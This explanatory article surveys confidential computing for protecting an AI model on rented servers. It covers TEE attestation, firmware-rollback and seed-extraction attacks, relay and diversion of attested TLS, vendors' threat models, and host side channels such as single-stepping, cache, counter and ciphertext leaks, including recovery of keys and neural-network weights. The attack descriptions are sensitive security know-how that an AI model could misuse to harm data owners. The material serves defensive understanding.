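The code that checks the GPU can be part of the VM's measured software, so a robot maker that has verified the VM can rely on that code to reject a bad GPU without contacting the GPU itself. Schambach and colleagues instead use a separate key service that runs in its own TEE. The VM sends it the reports for both processors, and a module in the VM's operating system then sends a signed hash of the AI application. The service releases the decryption keys only after all of these checks succeed. With either approach, the customer has to trust NVIDIA too.

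NVIDIA's H100 design is more complete than many others. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 TEE designs for GPUs and other accelerators, most of them academic. They found that most lack components they consider essential for correct attestation. The H100 has a hardware root of trust on the GPU itself, while 42 of the 51 designs depend heavily on the main processor's TEE.

### What the report leaves open

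Attestation doesn't check the quality of the measured software, so a loader with a backdoor would still pass. The robot maker can avoid this problem by building the loader from source code it has reviewed. Apple lets outsiders check the software of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on users' data, by publishing every production build in a public log. As Unmitigated Risk explains, users' devices connect only to machines whose measurements match the log.

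The measurement describes the VM only as it was at launch. If an attacker exploits a bug in the loader an hour later, a new SEV-SNP report will contain the same launch measurement. Requesting reports more often won't detect the exploit, although it can reveal that the VM has restarted with different software.

A report contains an identifier for the chip, but not its location or owner. A server in a guarded data center and one in an attacker's garage can both produce valid reports. Location matters because the report shows very little about physical tampering. AMD's current firmware checks the memory for aliasing at startup, and the report shows whether it completed the check. The report does not show whether someone attached an interposer that changed the memory's behavior after the check. Researchers have used interposers to steal signing keys and overwrite measurements.

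Asad and colleagues note that a cloud provider usually runs the hypervisor and also owns the building. Under SEV-SNP's threat model, the provider may be hostile in running the hypervisor but is trusted not to attack the hardware.

### Outdated machines that still pass

Researchers regularly find flaws in TEEs, so the version check matters as much as the measurement. The robot maker can require a version that includes the latest fixes, but then it can't use machines that haven't received them.

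*SGX.Fail*, a study that van Schaik and colleagues first released in 2022, examined Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, and PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs. Both continued to trust SGX processors with publicly known flaws. The researchers suspected that this was because Intel's long update timelines and complicated manual update process made vendors choose between security and supporting users who had not yet updated. From Secret Network, they extracted a master key that could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

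Even a strict version check fails if an outdated machine can sign as an updated one. AMD's SEV and SEV-ES had this problem because each chip used the same signing key for all firmware versions. An attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports with any version number.

SEV-SNP was meant to solve it by deriving a different key for each version. Every chip has a root seed, a secret 256-bit number that AMD stores in fuses, which are tiny components that the factory sets permanently. Each time the machine starts, code in the chip's permanent memory puts the seed through a one-way hash function H many times. In simplified form, if S₂₅₅ is the root seed, then

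Sₙ₋₁ = H(Sₙ)

and firmware with version number n gets the key that comes from Sₙ. Version 11 gets its key after 244 hashes and version 10 after 245. Anyone who has S₁₁ can hash it once to get S₁₀, but nobody can run the hash backwards to get S₁₁ from S₁₀.

Suppose firmware version 10 has a serious bug and version 11 fixes it. The robot maker tells its key server to accept only version 11 or later. An attacker can reinstall version 10 and take over the PSP completely, but gets only the keys for version 10 and earlier. AMD issues certificates that match each key to its version, so the attacker cannot produce a valid report for version 11. The real system applies this scheme to several layers of firmware, each with its own version number from 0 to 255.

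All of this depends on keeping the root seed secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from a third-generation EPYC processor (Milan) using only software. Their attacker controls the host and can replace its firmware, which can be done through a server's remote management controller.

Shen and Qin first got their own code running on the PSP by installing old firmware with a flaw that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021. Milan checked AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but did not check the decrypted result. AMD had responded to the flaw by raising the version number, and this fix still worked because controlling the old firmware gave Shen and Qin only the old keys.

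Shen and Qin then found a second flaw. The chip prevented software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them. They worked out two ways to recover the seed using this write access. An earlier extraction had required a complex physical attack.

An attacker who has the seed can compute S₁₁ and every other value in the chain, including those for versions AMD has not released. A machine with vulnerable firmware can then pass the robot maker's version check. The attacker doesn't need to run the loader in a TEE, because an ordinary program could sign a report that contains the expected measurement and the attacker's own public key, and the key server would send it the model's decryption key.

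AMD can renew the signing keys after a patch, but no patch can replace the seed in the fuses or the code that runs first at startup. Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the fuses and an integrity check on the seed, which Milan's design includes but leaves switched off. They reported the first attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a security notice about the first. They demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. Fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks the first step.

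### Diverting a connection to another machine

A stolen key does the most damage when customers will accept it from any machine. Suppose a robot in a warehouse sends camera images to the company's confidential VM, which uses them to improve the model. Before sending anything, the robot should check the VM's attestation report and confirm that it comes from the machine that will receive the images. Protocols that combine a report with an encrypted connection for this purpose are called attested TLS.

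In ordinary TLS, a server presents a certificate in which a recognized authority confirms that the server's key belongs to a particular web address, such as the robot maker's. Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a send attestation evidence in place of this certificate. The server signs the opening exchange, or handshake, with a short-lived key that the evidence contains. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that clients using these protocols never verify the server's identity, so the robot learns which software the server is running but not whose server it is.

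This makes a diversion attack possible. An attacker who controls part of the network redirects the robot's connection to a compromised machine, which presents a report with the right measurement. The robot accepts the report and sends the images to the attacker. According to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, the attacker also needs the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The seed from a single Milan processor would be enough if the robot accepts reports from Milan machines. Other researchers have forged reports by corrupting memory tables.

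The robot could check an ordinary certificate as well as the report. The attacker would then need the company's private key in addition to the stolen attestation key.

### Relaying a genuine report

In a relay attack, the attacker passes on genuine evidence from the company's VM, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. To prevent this, the evidence must include a value that ties it to one particular connection, and designers have proposed several such values.

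During a TLS handshake, the two sides agree on a shared secret. They combine it with the messages they have exchanged to produce handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake. They then produce application keys, which encrypt the actual data. In the robot's case, the evidence should be tied to the application keys, because those protect the images.

*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reports tests of seven ways to bind evidence that the server sends during the handshake. The tests used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found all seven vulnerable to relay attacks. Three tied the evidence to the shared secret, but none tied it to the handshake keys or the application keys. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both sides compute from the connection's secrets partway through the handshake.

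| Value that binds the evidence | Where designers used it | What it ties the evidence to |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier specification | None of the connection's secrets |
| Client's attestation nonce | No product listed | None of the connection's secrets |
| Early exporter | No product listed | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | No product listed | None of the connection's secrets |
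| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed | Shared secret |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification | None of the connection's secrets |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A proposed IETF standard, since withdrawn | Shared secret |

An attacker can easily get around a nonce alone by passing the robot's nonce to the real VM and returning the VM's evidence to the robot. The evidence is new and genuine, but it isn't tied to the attacker's encryption keys.

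Adding the server's public key helps because the attacker then needs the matching private key to complete the handshake, but the attack works again if that key leaks. Sardar et al. propose a mechanism that ties the evidence to the handshake keys, but doubt that any method can tie it to the application keys from within the handshake without further assumptions. This is difficult because the application keys in TLS 1.3 depend on the handshake messages, including the one that carries the evidence, so the server has to send the evidence before those keys exist.

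### How serious is the flaw?

CVE-2026-33697 is a vulnerability in Cocos AI, a system for running AI jobs on confidential data. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. An attacker must first extract the short-lived TLS key to relay or divert the session. The official record rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) lists no complete workaround, but suggests partial measures such as current firmware, stricter checks of the report, and ordinary certificates for both sides.

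An attacker may be able to obtain a private key used inside a TEE even when the TEE itself works as designed. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signaling success. Software that used these numbers to create a TLS key might produce one that an attacker could guess. The PSP would still sign the report, because it doesn't examine how the VM's software made the key. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026), one of whom works for Google Cloud, also identify this key as the weak point.

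Sardar and colleagues go further and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare its severity score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware, and with two physical attacks that have no score. This comparison is not very informative, because manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The missing scores reflect that policy, not how much damage the attacks can do.

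The paper's September 2026 list of 14 published advisories and records counts the original Cocos flaw three times, because the developers, the CVE program and the European Union's cybersecurity agency each published an entry. Some of the other entries concern different mistakes. For example, one version of Cocos could accept SEV-SNP evidence even when the field that should bind it to the connection was empty. This is worse than a weak binding, but developers can fix it without changing the protocol.

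### Replies from vendors and the IETF

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and Cocos AI published its advisory in March 2026. Cocos AI's developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, also wrote about the design's limitations in *TLS and TEEs*. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project was closed in July, and Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published an advisory a week later. In September, another vendor, Privasys, dropped the vulnerable method from two of its software libraries. At that point Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, making it the largest product involved.

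Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but objects to headlines about a broken "core trust mechanism". Its article *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation still work. That is a fair description of the relay attacks. But diversion attacks begin with a failure of the hardware or its keys, and the protocol then lets one failure anywhere affect all its users.

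The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. Its charter calls for formal analysis of the protocol alongside the specification, and does not allow the group to change TLS itself. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) still proposes sending evidence during the handshake. The draft was revised in August, but Sardar says it remains vulnerable. In *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, Rescorla objected that the draft adds a message to TLS and changes how it derives keys, which the charter forbids, but took no position on the draft's security.

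The main alternative is to finish an ordinary TLS handshake first and attest afterwards. In the version that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented to the group, the client asks for evidence over the finished connection, and the server replies with a message tied to that connection. The application keys exist by then, so the evidence can be tied to them. The server can also repeat the procedure later without a new handshake. But the connection is usable before the check is complete. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, Paul Wouters asked how a formal analysis could rule out an application that sends data too early. In the robot's case, the company's software would have to hold back the images until it had verified the evidence.

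*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another approach that works with existing TLS software. In each handshake, the server creates a new secret number y and sends the client a public value Y computed from it. The proposed system puts a hash of Y in the attestation evidence, and the client compares it with the Y from its own connection. An attacker who relays the evidence would need y to complete the handshake, so the method depends on the VM's operating system and TLS software to generate y properly and keep it secret. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding needs to include a secret that both sides share, whereas Y is public.

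None of these bindings shows where the machine is. The robot maker could keep a list of its provider's chip identifiers and reject all others, but participants in the SEAT discussions have asked how a customer would get a trustworthy list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the server also prove which organization its machine belongs to. If that organization keeps attackers away from its hardware, an attacker can't divert the connection to a machine they physically control. The proposal would not stop a dishonest administrator inside the organization from using a software attack like the one on Milan. The robot maker would also have to trust the cloud provider again, for physical security.

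## Which attackers do Intel and AMD say they defend against?

Intel and AMD both say their TEEs withstand a malicious host. Neither company promises that a protected program will keep running, and both leave it to the customer's software to defend against most side channels. Their positions on physical attacks vary by product and have changed over time. Intel built the original SGX to withstand tampering with the memory modules, but for current server products, both companies call physical attacks on the memory of a running machine out of scope.

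The table summarizes Intel's and AMD's white papers and security bulletins. "Claimed" means the company says the product protects against the attack, "excluded" means the company says it does not, and "left to the user" means the customer's own software has to defend against it. Transient execution attacks recover data from instructions that a processor runs speculatively and then discards.

| Attack | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
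|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Malicious BIOS | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Malicious devices | Claimed for enclave memory; data sent to devices left to the user | Claimed for private memory; data sent to devices left to the user | Claimed for private memory; data sent to devices left to the user |
| Cache and timing side channels | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user |
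| Transient execution | Some variants left to the user | TDX module limits some variants; others left to the user | Optional protection against one variant |
| Passive physical access to memory | Original: claimed. Server version: claimed only if the attacker sees the memory once | Early white papers: claimed. Since November 2025: claimed only if the attacker sees the memory once | Memory removed from a stopped machine: claimed. Running machine: excluded by a 2025 bulletin |
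| Active physical tampering | Original: claimed. Server version: excluded | Logical integrity: excluded. Cryptographic integrity: partly claimed | Excluded |
| Replay of old memory | By the host: claimed. Physical: claimed for the original, excluded for the server version | By the host: claimed. Physical: excluded | By the host: claimed. Physical: excluded |
| Denial of service by the host | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

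The claims in the table are statements of intent. AMD's January 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP opens with a notice that readers should treat every description in it as a goal, not a guarantee of performance.

### Hostile software and devices

For SEV-SNP, AMD trusts the customer's VM and the processor chip, including its secure processor (PSP). It treats everything else as malicious, including the BIOS, the hypervisor, other VMs and any attached device, and assumes that these may work together.

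AMD promised less for the earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES. It assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning that the provider had good intentions but its software might contain bugs. AMD has never claimed that a rented machine with only SEV-ES would protect the robot maker from a deliberate attack by the provider.

Intel makes similar trust assumptions for TDX. It trusts the processor, the TDX module, Intel's signed loaders and the enclave that signs attestation reports, but not the BIOS, the hypervisor, devices or the machine's administrator. A later edition of Intel's TDX white paper describes a "system software adversary", which can be the host's software, a data center administrator, a developer or a technician.

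According to an Intel presentation, VMs in TDX 1.0 and 1.5 trust no devices. A newer extension, TDX Connect, lets a VM give chosen devices, such as a GPU, access to its private memory. Under both companies' designs, the customer is responsible for protecting data that leaves the VM, and AMD strongly recommends encrypting the whole disk.

### Leaks that customers must prevent

AMD says its hardware does not specifically prevent attacks that observe shared parts of the processor, such as caches. It asks programmers to write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, to resist these attacks. The usual method is to make the program access the same memory addresses in the same order whatever secret it is processing.

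AMD also does not claim to defend against fingerprinting, in which the host identifies the program in a VM from its memory accesses or the processor's performance counters. AMD argues that the contents of a database are usually more sensitive than the version of the database software. This argument assumes that a program's behavior reveals only which program is running, but behavior can also depend on the data.

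Intel took the same position in April 2026, after researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from TDX VMs. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent such leaks by following Intel's guidance. But Intel acknowledges in its 2026 paper on memory protection that the hardware that stops the host from attacking a TEE's memory through the caches can also give the host a more precise side channel, down to a single 64-byte line.

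Intel and AMD take only part of the responsibility for stopping transient execution attacks. In 2018, Intel told SGX developers that software, not a microcode update, would have to stop an attack called bounds check bypass, in which the processor runs ahead of a check that keeps a program within its own data. Intel says the TDX module can clear the processor's branch predictions when it switches between VMs, so that one VM cannot influence what another runs speculatively. AMD offers optional protection against a hypervisor that manipulates branch predictions.

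### Denial of service

AMD promises availability to the cloud provider but not to the customer. The hypervisor can always regain control or forcibly shut a VM down, so no VM can take over the machine, but AMD doesn't promise the customer even a minimum running time. A presentation by AMD includes a threat model headed "Untrusted Cloud Provider", in which the provider is still trusted to keep the VM available.

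Intel also says that TDX does not aim to protect a VM from denial of service by the hypervisor. Swidowski and colleagues explain that a hypervisor can withhold the resources the VM needs. A provider needs this power to share a server among customers.

The exclusion also affects the integrity guarantee, because both TDX and SEV-SNP may stop a VM when the host interferes with its memory. An attacker who can't secretly change the robot maker's model can still stop the program that uses it. Stopping a program on a training server wastes time and money, but stopping one that controls a moving machine could be dangerous.

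### What the white papers promised about physical access

Intel and AMD both say they protect against cold boot attacks on stolen memory modules. Their documents differ on attackers who watch or alter the memory while the machine is running.

Intel's position is clearest for the server version of SGX. In March 2021, Johnson and colleagues wrote that against physical attacks it does not protect the integrity or freshness of data, and that it protects confidentiality only against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once.

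Intel promised more for TDX. Its original white paper lists defenses against "capturing, modifying, relocating, splicing, and aliasing memory contents" through the memory interface, and excludes only physical replay. The later edition adds a "hardware adversary", such as a cloud provider's technician who taps the DDR bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory modules. Intel warns that TDX stops only some physical techniques, but its table of hardware attacks marks the extraction of readable data as mitigated and lists only replay within the same VM as unmitigated.

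Kodalapura, who leads a team of security researchers at Intel, also lists protection against simple physical attacks, "such as memory probing", among TDX's main objectives. Intel corrected this impression in its paper on memory protection, first issued in November 2025, which rates physical confidentiality as only "Partial". Intel gives the same reason there that Johnson and colleagues gave for SGX more than four years earlier.

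The later white paper says TDX uses cryptographic integrity by default, whereas De Meulemeester and colleagues say the default is logical integrity. The robot maker can check which mode a machine has enabled by looking at the certificates used in attestation.

AMD's 2020 white paper puts attacks on the integrity of running memory out of scope, on the grounds that they are very complex and need "a significant level of local access and resources". The paper's table of threats has two rows for physical attacks, one for analysis of memory from a stopped machine and one for active corruption of memory while the VM runs. Neither covers an attacker who only observes a running machine.

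### The bulletins of 2025

In September 2025, researchers reported that they could use a physical device to redirect memory addresses on an SEV-SNP machine. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD declined to release a fix, citing its table of threats. The table supports this refusal because it excludes attacks that actively interfere with running memory, as this one does.

The next attack, TEE.fail, was passive. Researchers used an interposer to read the encrypted traffic between the processor and a DDR5 memory module. AMD responded on October 28 with security bulletin AMD-SB-3040, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The company said it did not plan to provide mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", and again cited the table.

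The table gives AMD less support this time, because the bulletin itself describes TEE.fail as an attack on the confidentiality of data at runtime, which neither physical row covers. AMD also wrote in the white paper that an attacker without the key "cannot decipher VM data that is stored in DRAM", the machine's main memory. A customer could reasonably have understood this to include an attacker who taps the wires. The bulletin therefore excludes more attacks than the white paper did.

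Intel said in two statements that recent attacks were out of scope. On October 27, Intel (2025) responded to WireTap, which read memory traffic on SGX servers, and Battering RAM, which redirected memory addresses. Citing the 2021 SGX paper, it said that both attacks were outside the protection that AES-XTS encryption offers. It also said that it would not issue a CVE (an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities). A day later, Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

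The earlier paper fully supports Intel on SGX. But TEE.fail also works against TDX, as SecurityWeek reported. TDX has the same technical limit because it uses the same kind of encryption as SGX, but customers who had read only Intel's early TDX white papers would not have known about that limit.

### Should physical attacks count?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier rejects the exclusion of physical attacks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he acknowledges that the attacks he discusses need physical access, but calls this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

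Companies' descriptions of these products help explain his view. Intel says on a product page that TDX makes data in memory "opaque" to cloud providers and operators. AMD's Singh recommends SEV-SNP for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". According to Johnson and colleagues, most providers would like to tell customers that "you don't have to trust us" to keep their data secret. Fortanix, a security software company, says in *What is Intel® SGX?* that an attacker cannot compromise data "even by physically probing the memory bus". Intel claimed this protection for the original SGX, but not for the server version.

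Customers have accepted such statements without question. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* tells researchers that even a malicious cloud operator cannot read or alter a confidential VM. The vendors claim this about an operator who attacks through software, but it is not true of one who also has someone physically attack the server.

Intel says customers should find out how well a machine's owner protects it physically. It offers Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a remote customer establish who physically controls a machine. The robot maker could use one to reject a server in an attacker's garage. But an endorsement from the cloud provider doesn't help if the provider is the attacker. Locks and guards also don't stop an authorized technician, whom Intel named as an adversary in its own white paper.

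AMD's two bulletins refer only to the published threat model and don't mention data center security. AMD said in 2020 that such attacks are too complex, but that reason is weaker now that university researchers have built working interposers.

The vendors also argue that stronger protection would use too much memory and slow programs down. This argument is strongest for freshness, because the original SGX's counters and tags would take up a quarter of a server's memory. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that Intel accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed and capacity. AMD's white paper contains no comparable estimate of the overhead.

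Overhead is a weaker argument against protecting integrity. Intel says that TDX's cryptographic integrity needs no extra memory bandwidth and no separately reserved memory, although it leaves less room for error correction. Intel recommends this kind of protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, so some physical protection is practical even on large servers.

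Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, argued that TEEs mainly protect data from malicious code on the same machine and prove what is running. He wrote that protecting a whole computer from physical attack would require tamper-resistant hardware like that in the specialized modules that store cryptographic keys.

Stubbs describes the current server products more accurately than much of their marketing does. AMD and Intel had excluded physical tampering for SEV-SNP and server SGX years before the 2025 attacks, so the exclusion was not a response to them. Schneier's objection is much stronger for TDX, because Intel had named the technician at the memory bus as an adversary and claimed some protection. All of these products are meant to protect the robot maker's model from the provider's software and remote administrators, but the robot maker still has to trust the provider to control who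 has physical access to the server.

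## What can a malicious host learn by watching a protected program?

A malicious host runs the machine, so it can work out a good deal from how a protected program behaves, even though it cannot simply read the program's memory. Researchers have recovered encryption keys, outlines of pictures and working imitations of neural networks this way. Processor flaws have also sometimes exposed the protected data itself to the host.

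Side channels exist on ordinary computers too. Another tenant on the same server can look for them, but has to take measurements while the victim runs at full speed and other programs disturb the shared caches. The host can assign the VM's memory, pause the VM at will, give it a processor core to itself, change the clock speed, and read the performance counters. It can often also restart the VM to watch it do the same work again. Wilke notes that this control greatly reduces measurement noise and adds side channels unavailable to an attacker without the host's privileges.

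### Which pages the program uses

When a program touches a page that the page tables mark as unavailable, a page fault occurs, and the processor interrupts the program and notifies the software that manages the memory. A malicious host can cause these faults by marking a VM's pages as unavailable. Each time the VM needs one, the host records which page it was, makes it available, and blocks the previous page again. The host never sees the pages' contents, but it learns the order in which the VM used them.

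Suppose the robot maker's VM signs software updates with RSA, a common signature method. The core of the calculation raises a number x to a secret power. A textbook way to do this goes through the secret's binary digits from left to right. For every digit, the program squares the running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies the result by x. If the secret is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the calculation runs like this:

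| Digit | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square, multiply | x |
| 1 | Square, multiply | x³ |
| 0 | Square | x⁶ |
| 1 | Square, multiply | x¹³ |

If the squaring code is on page S and the multiplication code is on page M, the host's list is S, M, S, M, S, S, M. A square with no multiplication after it means the digit was 0, so the key is 1101. The thousands of digits in a real key would leak in the same way. The host has to know roughly how the program works, which is easy to find out for open-source cryptographic libraries.

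Xu and colleagues, cited by Wilke, introduced this attack in 2015 and used it on programs that decode images. A decoder does less work on the flat parts of a picture than on the detailed parts, so the sequence of memory pages it accesses can reveal outlines. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes how a host can also recover secret programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format, from the address information that SEV-SNP exposes.

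SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all leave this channel open. Intel has added countermeasures against finer-grained observation to SGX and TDX, but Wilke points out that neither stops page-fault attacks.

### One instruction at a time

A 4 KB page can hold about a thousand instructions, so a list of pages leaves out much of what the program does. The host can get a much finer record with the processor's timer, which operating systems normally use to switch between programs. It sets the timer to go off just after the protected program resumes, so that the program completes one instruction before the next interrupt. SGX-Step, a framework that Van Bulck and colleagues released in 2017, made this technique, called single-stepping, practical against enclaves. *SEV-Step* (Wilke and colleagues, 2023) did the same for AMD's confidential VMs, which was harder because a VM runs a whole operating system that handles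 its own interrupts.

If the timer goes off too early, the program makes no progress. The host has to recognize these "zero-steps" and leave them out of its count.

Suppose the robot maker moves the squaring and multiplication code onto the same page. The page list no longer separates them, but the host can count the instructions the program runs for each digit. In a toy version where a 0 takes 20 instructions and a 1 takes 35, the counts are 35, 35, 20 and 35, which again gives 1101.

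Single-stepping also works on neural networks. *DNN Latency Sequencing* uses it to extract a network's architecture, such as the number and types of its layers, from an SGX enclave. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights. An activation function is a simple calculation that a network applies to each neuron's output, and some libraries use different code for different ranges of values. The host can see which code runs, and if it can also choose the inputs, it can find where the program switches code.

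For example, suppose a neuron computes wx + b, where x is the input and w and b are secret. The library switches methods when the result passes 0 and again when it passes 9. The attacker tries different inputs and finds that the switches happen at x = 2 and x = 5. Then 2w + b = 0 and 5w + b = 9, so w = 3 and b = −6. The researchers used this principle to recover all the first-layer weights of a small network. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker cannot choose their inputs directly. They also found activation functions that leak in this way in popular machine-learning frameworks.

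### TDXdown

Intel responded to single-stepping with AEX-Notify, an SGX feature. After every interrupt, the enclave first runs a short piece of its own code that loads the memory it will need next. Attackers usually slow down the next instruction so that the timer can catch it, and loading the memory early prevents this.

TDX had a countermeasure from the start. The TDX module measures how long a VM ran before it was interrupted. If the time is suspiciously short, the module switches to a prevention mode that lets the VM run a small random number of instructions before control returns to the host, so the host can't tell exactly how far the VM got.

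In October 2024, Wilke and colleagues published two ways to bypass this, under the name TDXdown. One exploits the module's reliance on elapsed time to detect an attack. The host controls the processor's clock speed and can slow it until even a single instruction takes long enough to look normal, so the prevention mode never starts.

The other attack, StumbleStepping, works even when the prevention mode is on. While the module is moving the VM forward, the module's activity reveals how many instructions the VM has run. The host cannot stop the VM at a chosen instruction, but in the signing example it only needs to know whether the VM ran 20 or 35 instructions. Wilke reports that the team recovered keys from wolfSSL and OpenSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries.

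SecurityWeek's *New CounterSEVeillance and TDXDown Attacks Target AMD and Intel TEEs* reports that Intel fixed the detection flaw in a TDX update, but rated it low severity and saw "very little risk in real world environments". Intel did not issue a CVE for StumbleStepping because it considered the technique outside the scope of these defenses. But both attacks require only what a malicious host already has.

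### Caches

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are much faster than main memory. To observe a VM, the host can fill part of a cache with its own data, let the VM run briefly, and then measure how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means the VM has pushed the data out, so the host can infer roughly which addresses the VM used. Ordinary attackers have used this method for years, but they see the combined effect of thousands of instructions. A host that also single-steps the VM can check the cache after every instruction.

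Cache attacks reveal which 64-byte line a program accesses, whereas page faults reveal only the 4 KB page. The finer detail matters when a program looks up values in a table at a position that depends on a secret, as older software versions of AES do. Most modern programs avoid these tables by using the processor's built-in AES instructions, but a hostile host may be able to make them use the tables again. Wilke describes how the host can trick Linux into decrypting a disk protected by LUKS2, the standard Linux disk encryption, with code that leaks the key through the cache. On an ordinary virtual machine this would hardly matter, because whoever controls the hypervisor can read the key from memory anyway.

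AMD's processors have another leak of this kind. The host can read a VM's encrypted memory while the VM uses the decrypted data, so the processor has to keep two cached copies consistent. To do so, it removes one copy when software accesses the other. By watching for these removals, the host can tell which 2 KB block of memory the VM has touched.

### Performance counters

Processors count events such as cache misses and completed instructions to help programmers find out why their software is slow. On AMD machines, the hypervisor could read these counters while a confidential VM was running.

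Suppose the robot maker pads its signing code so that it runs 35 instructions whether a digit is 0 or 1. The code still contains a conditional jump, an instruction that skips ahead only if the digit is 0. The host steps the program through the jump and reads the counter for jumps taken, which goes up by one only if the digit is 0.

Researchers from Graz University of Technology and the Fraunhofer research institutes used this method on SEV-SNP in CounterSEVeillance, published in October 2024. The attack also reveals how long divisions take, which can depend on the numbers involved. According to SecurityWeek, the team extracted a full 4,096-bit RSA key in minutes from a single signature by the Mbed TLS library. They also recovered a six-digit one-time login code in about 30 guesses, out of a million possible codes.

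AMD confirmed that no version of SEV protected the counters, but it planned to keep a VM's counters separate from the host's, starting with its Zen 5 processors.

### Repeated ciphertext

A careful programmer can remove the jump altogether. The program computes both the square S and the product P for every digit d, and then combines them:

R = S + d(P − S)

The result R equals S if d is 0 and P if d is 1. The program is constant-time, meaning that it runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses in both cases, so the host learns nothing about d from page faults, instruction counts, caches or performance counters.

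But SEV-SNP encrypts memory deterministically, and the host can read the ciphertext unless ciphertext hiding is on. Suppose the program writes S to memory and then overwrites it with R. The two values are identical when the current binary digit of the secret is 0, so the ciphertext changes only when the digit is 1. For the secret 13, the host sees a change, a change, no change and a change, and reads 1101, even though the code's branches and memory addresses don't depend on the secret.

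Li and colleagues demonstrated such an attack, CipherLeaks, in 2021. Each time a VM paused, the processor encrypted its registers and saved them at fixed addresses. The host could pause the VM at chosen moments and compare the ciphertexts, which let the team recover RSA and elliptic-curve keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL. AMD's fix mixed a fresh random value into the saved registers. Wilke and colleagues then showed that the rest of a VM's memory leaks in the same way. For example, when a program hands control to the VM's operating system, the operating system stores the program's registers in ordinary memory, where AMD's fix does not apply.

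These leaks are hard to spot in source code because a pattern that looks safe may still write the same value twice. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that automatically searches cryptographic software for them. SGX and TDX hide the ciphertext from the host.

### HyperTheft

The robot maker may worry more about its model than its keys. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that ciphertext can reveal what a neural network does. Such networks seem relatively safe because they mostly multiply matrices, using the same instructions and addresses whatever the weights are.

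The weights leak only indirectly, through intermediate results, because the program loads them before it starts and then leaves them unchanged in memory. A network adds up many products and repeatedly writes the running total to the same address. Sometimes the new total equals the old one, so the ciphertext stays the same. How often and where this happens depends partly on the weights, but the link is far too indirect for the host to calculate each one, and a few wrong values among millions can make a network useless.

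Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for different weights that do the same job. Many such sets exist, since training the same network twice produces different weights. To illustrate this, they trained 40,000 small networks on a simple task, and the successful ones had widely scattered weights.

The attack uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights for another network. The attacker first collects public data of the same general type as the victim's, such as other X-ray images if the victim analyzes X-rays, and creates many small tasks from it. Ten kinds of image, for instance, give 45 pairs to tell apart. The attacker trains a network for each task, records the ciphertext pattern it produces, and trains the hypernetwork to turn such patterns into working weights. The hypernetwork then receives a pattern from the real victim and generates weights for a surrogate, a new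 network that imitates the victim's.

The attacker needs to know only the type of input and whether the victim sorts inputs into categories or predicts a number. It doesn't need to know the network's structure, query the network, or have examples from its training data. One run of the victim is enough for a two-way choice or a numerical prediction. With more categories, the attack treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question and needs one run for each.

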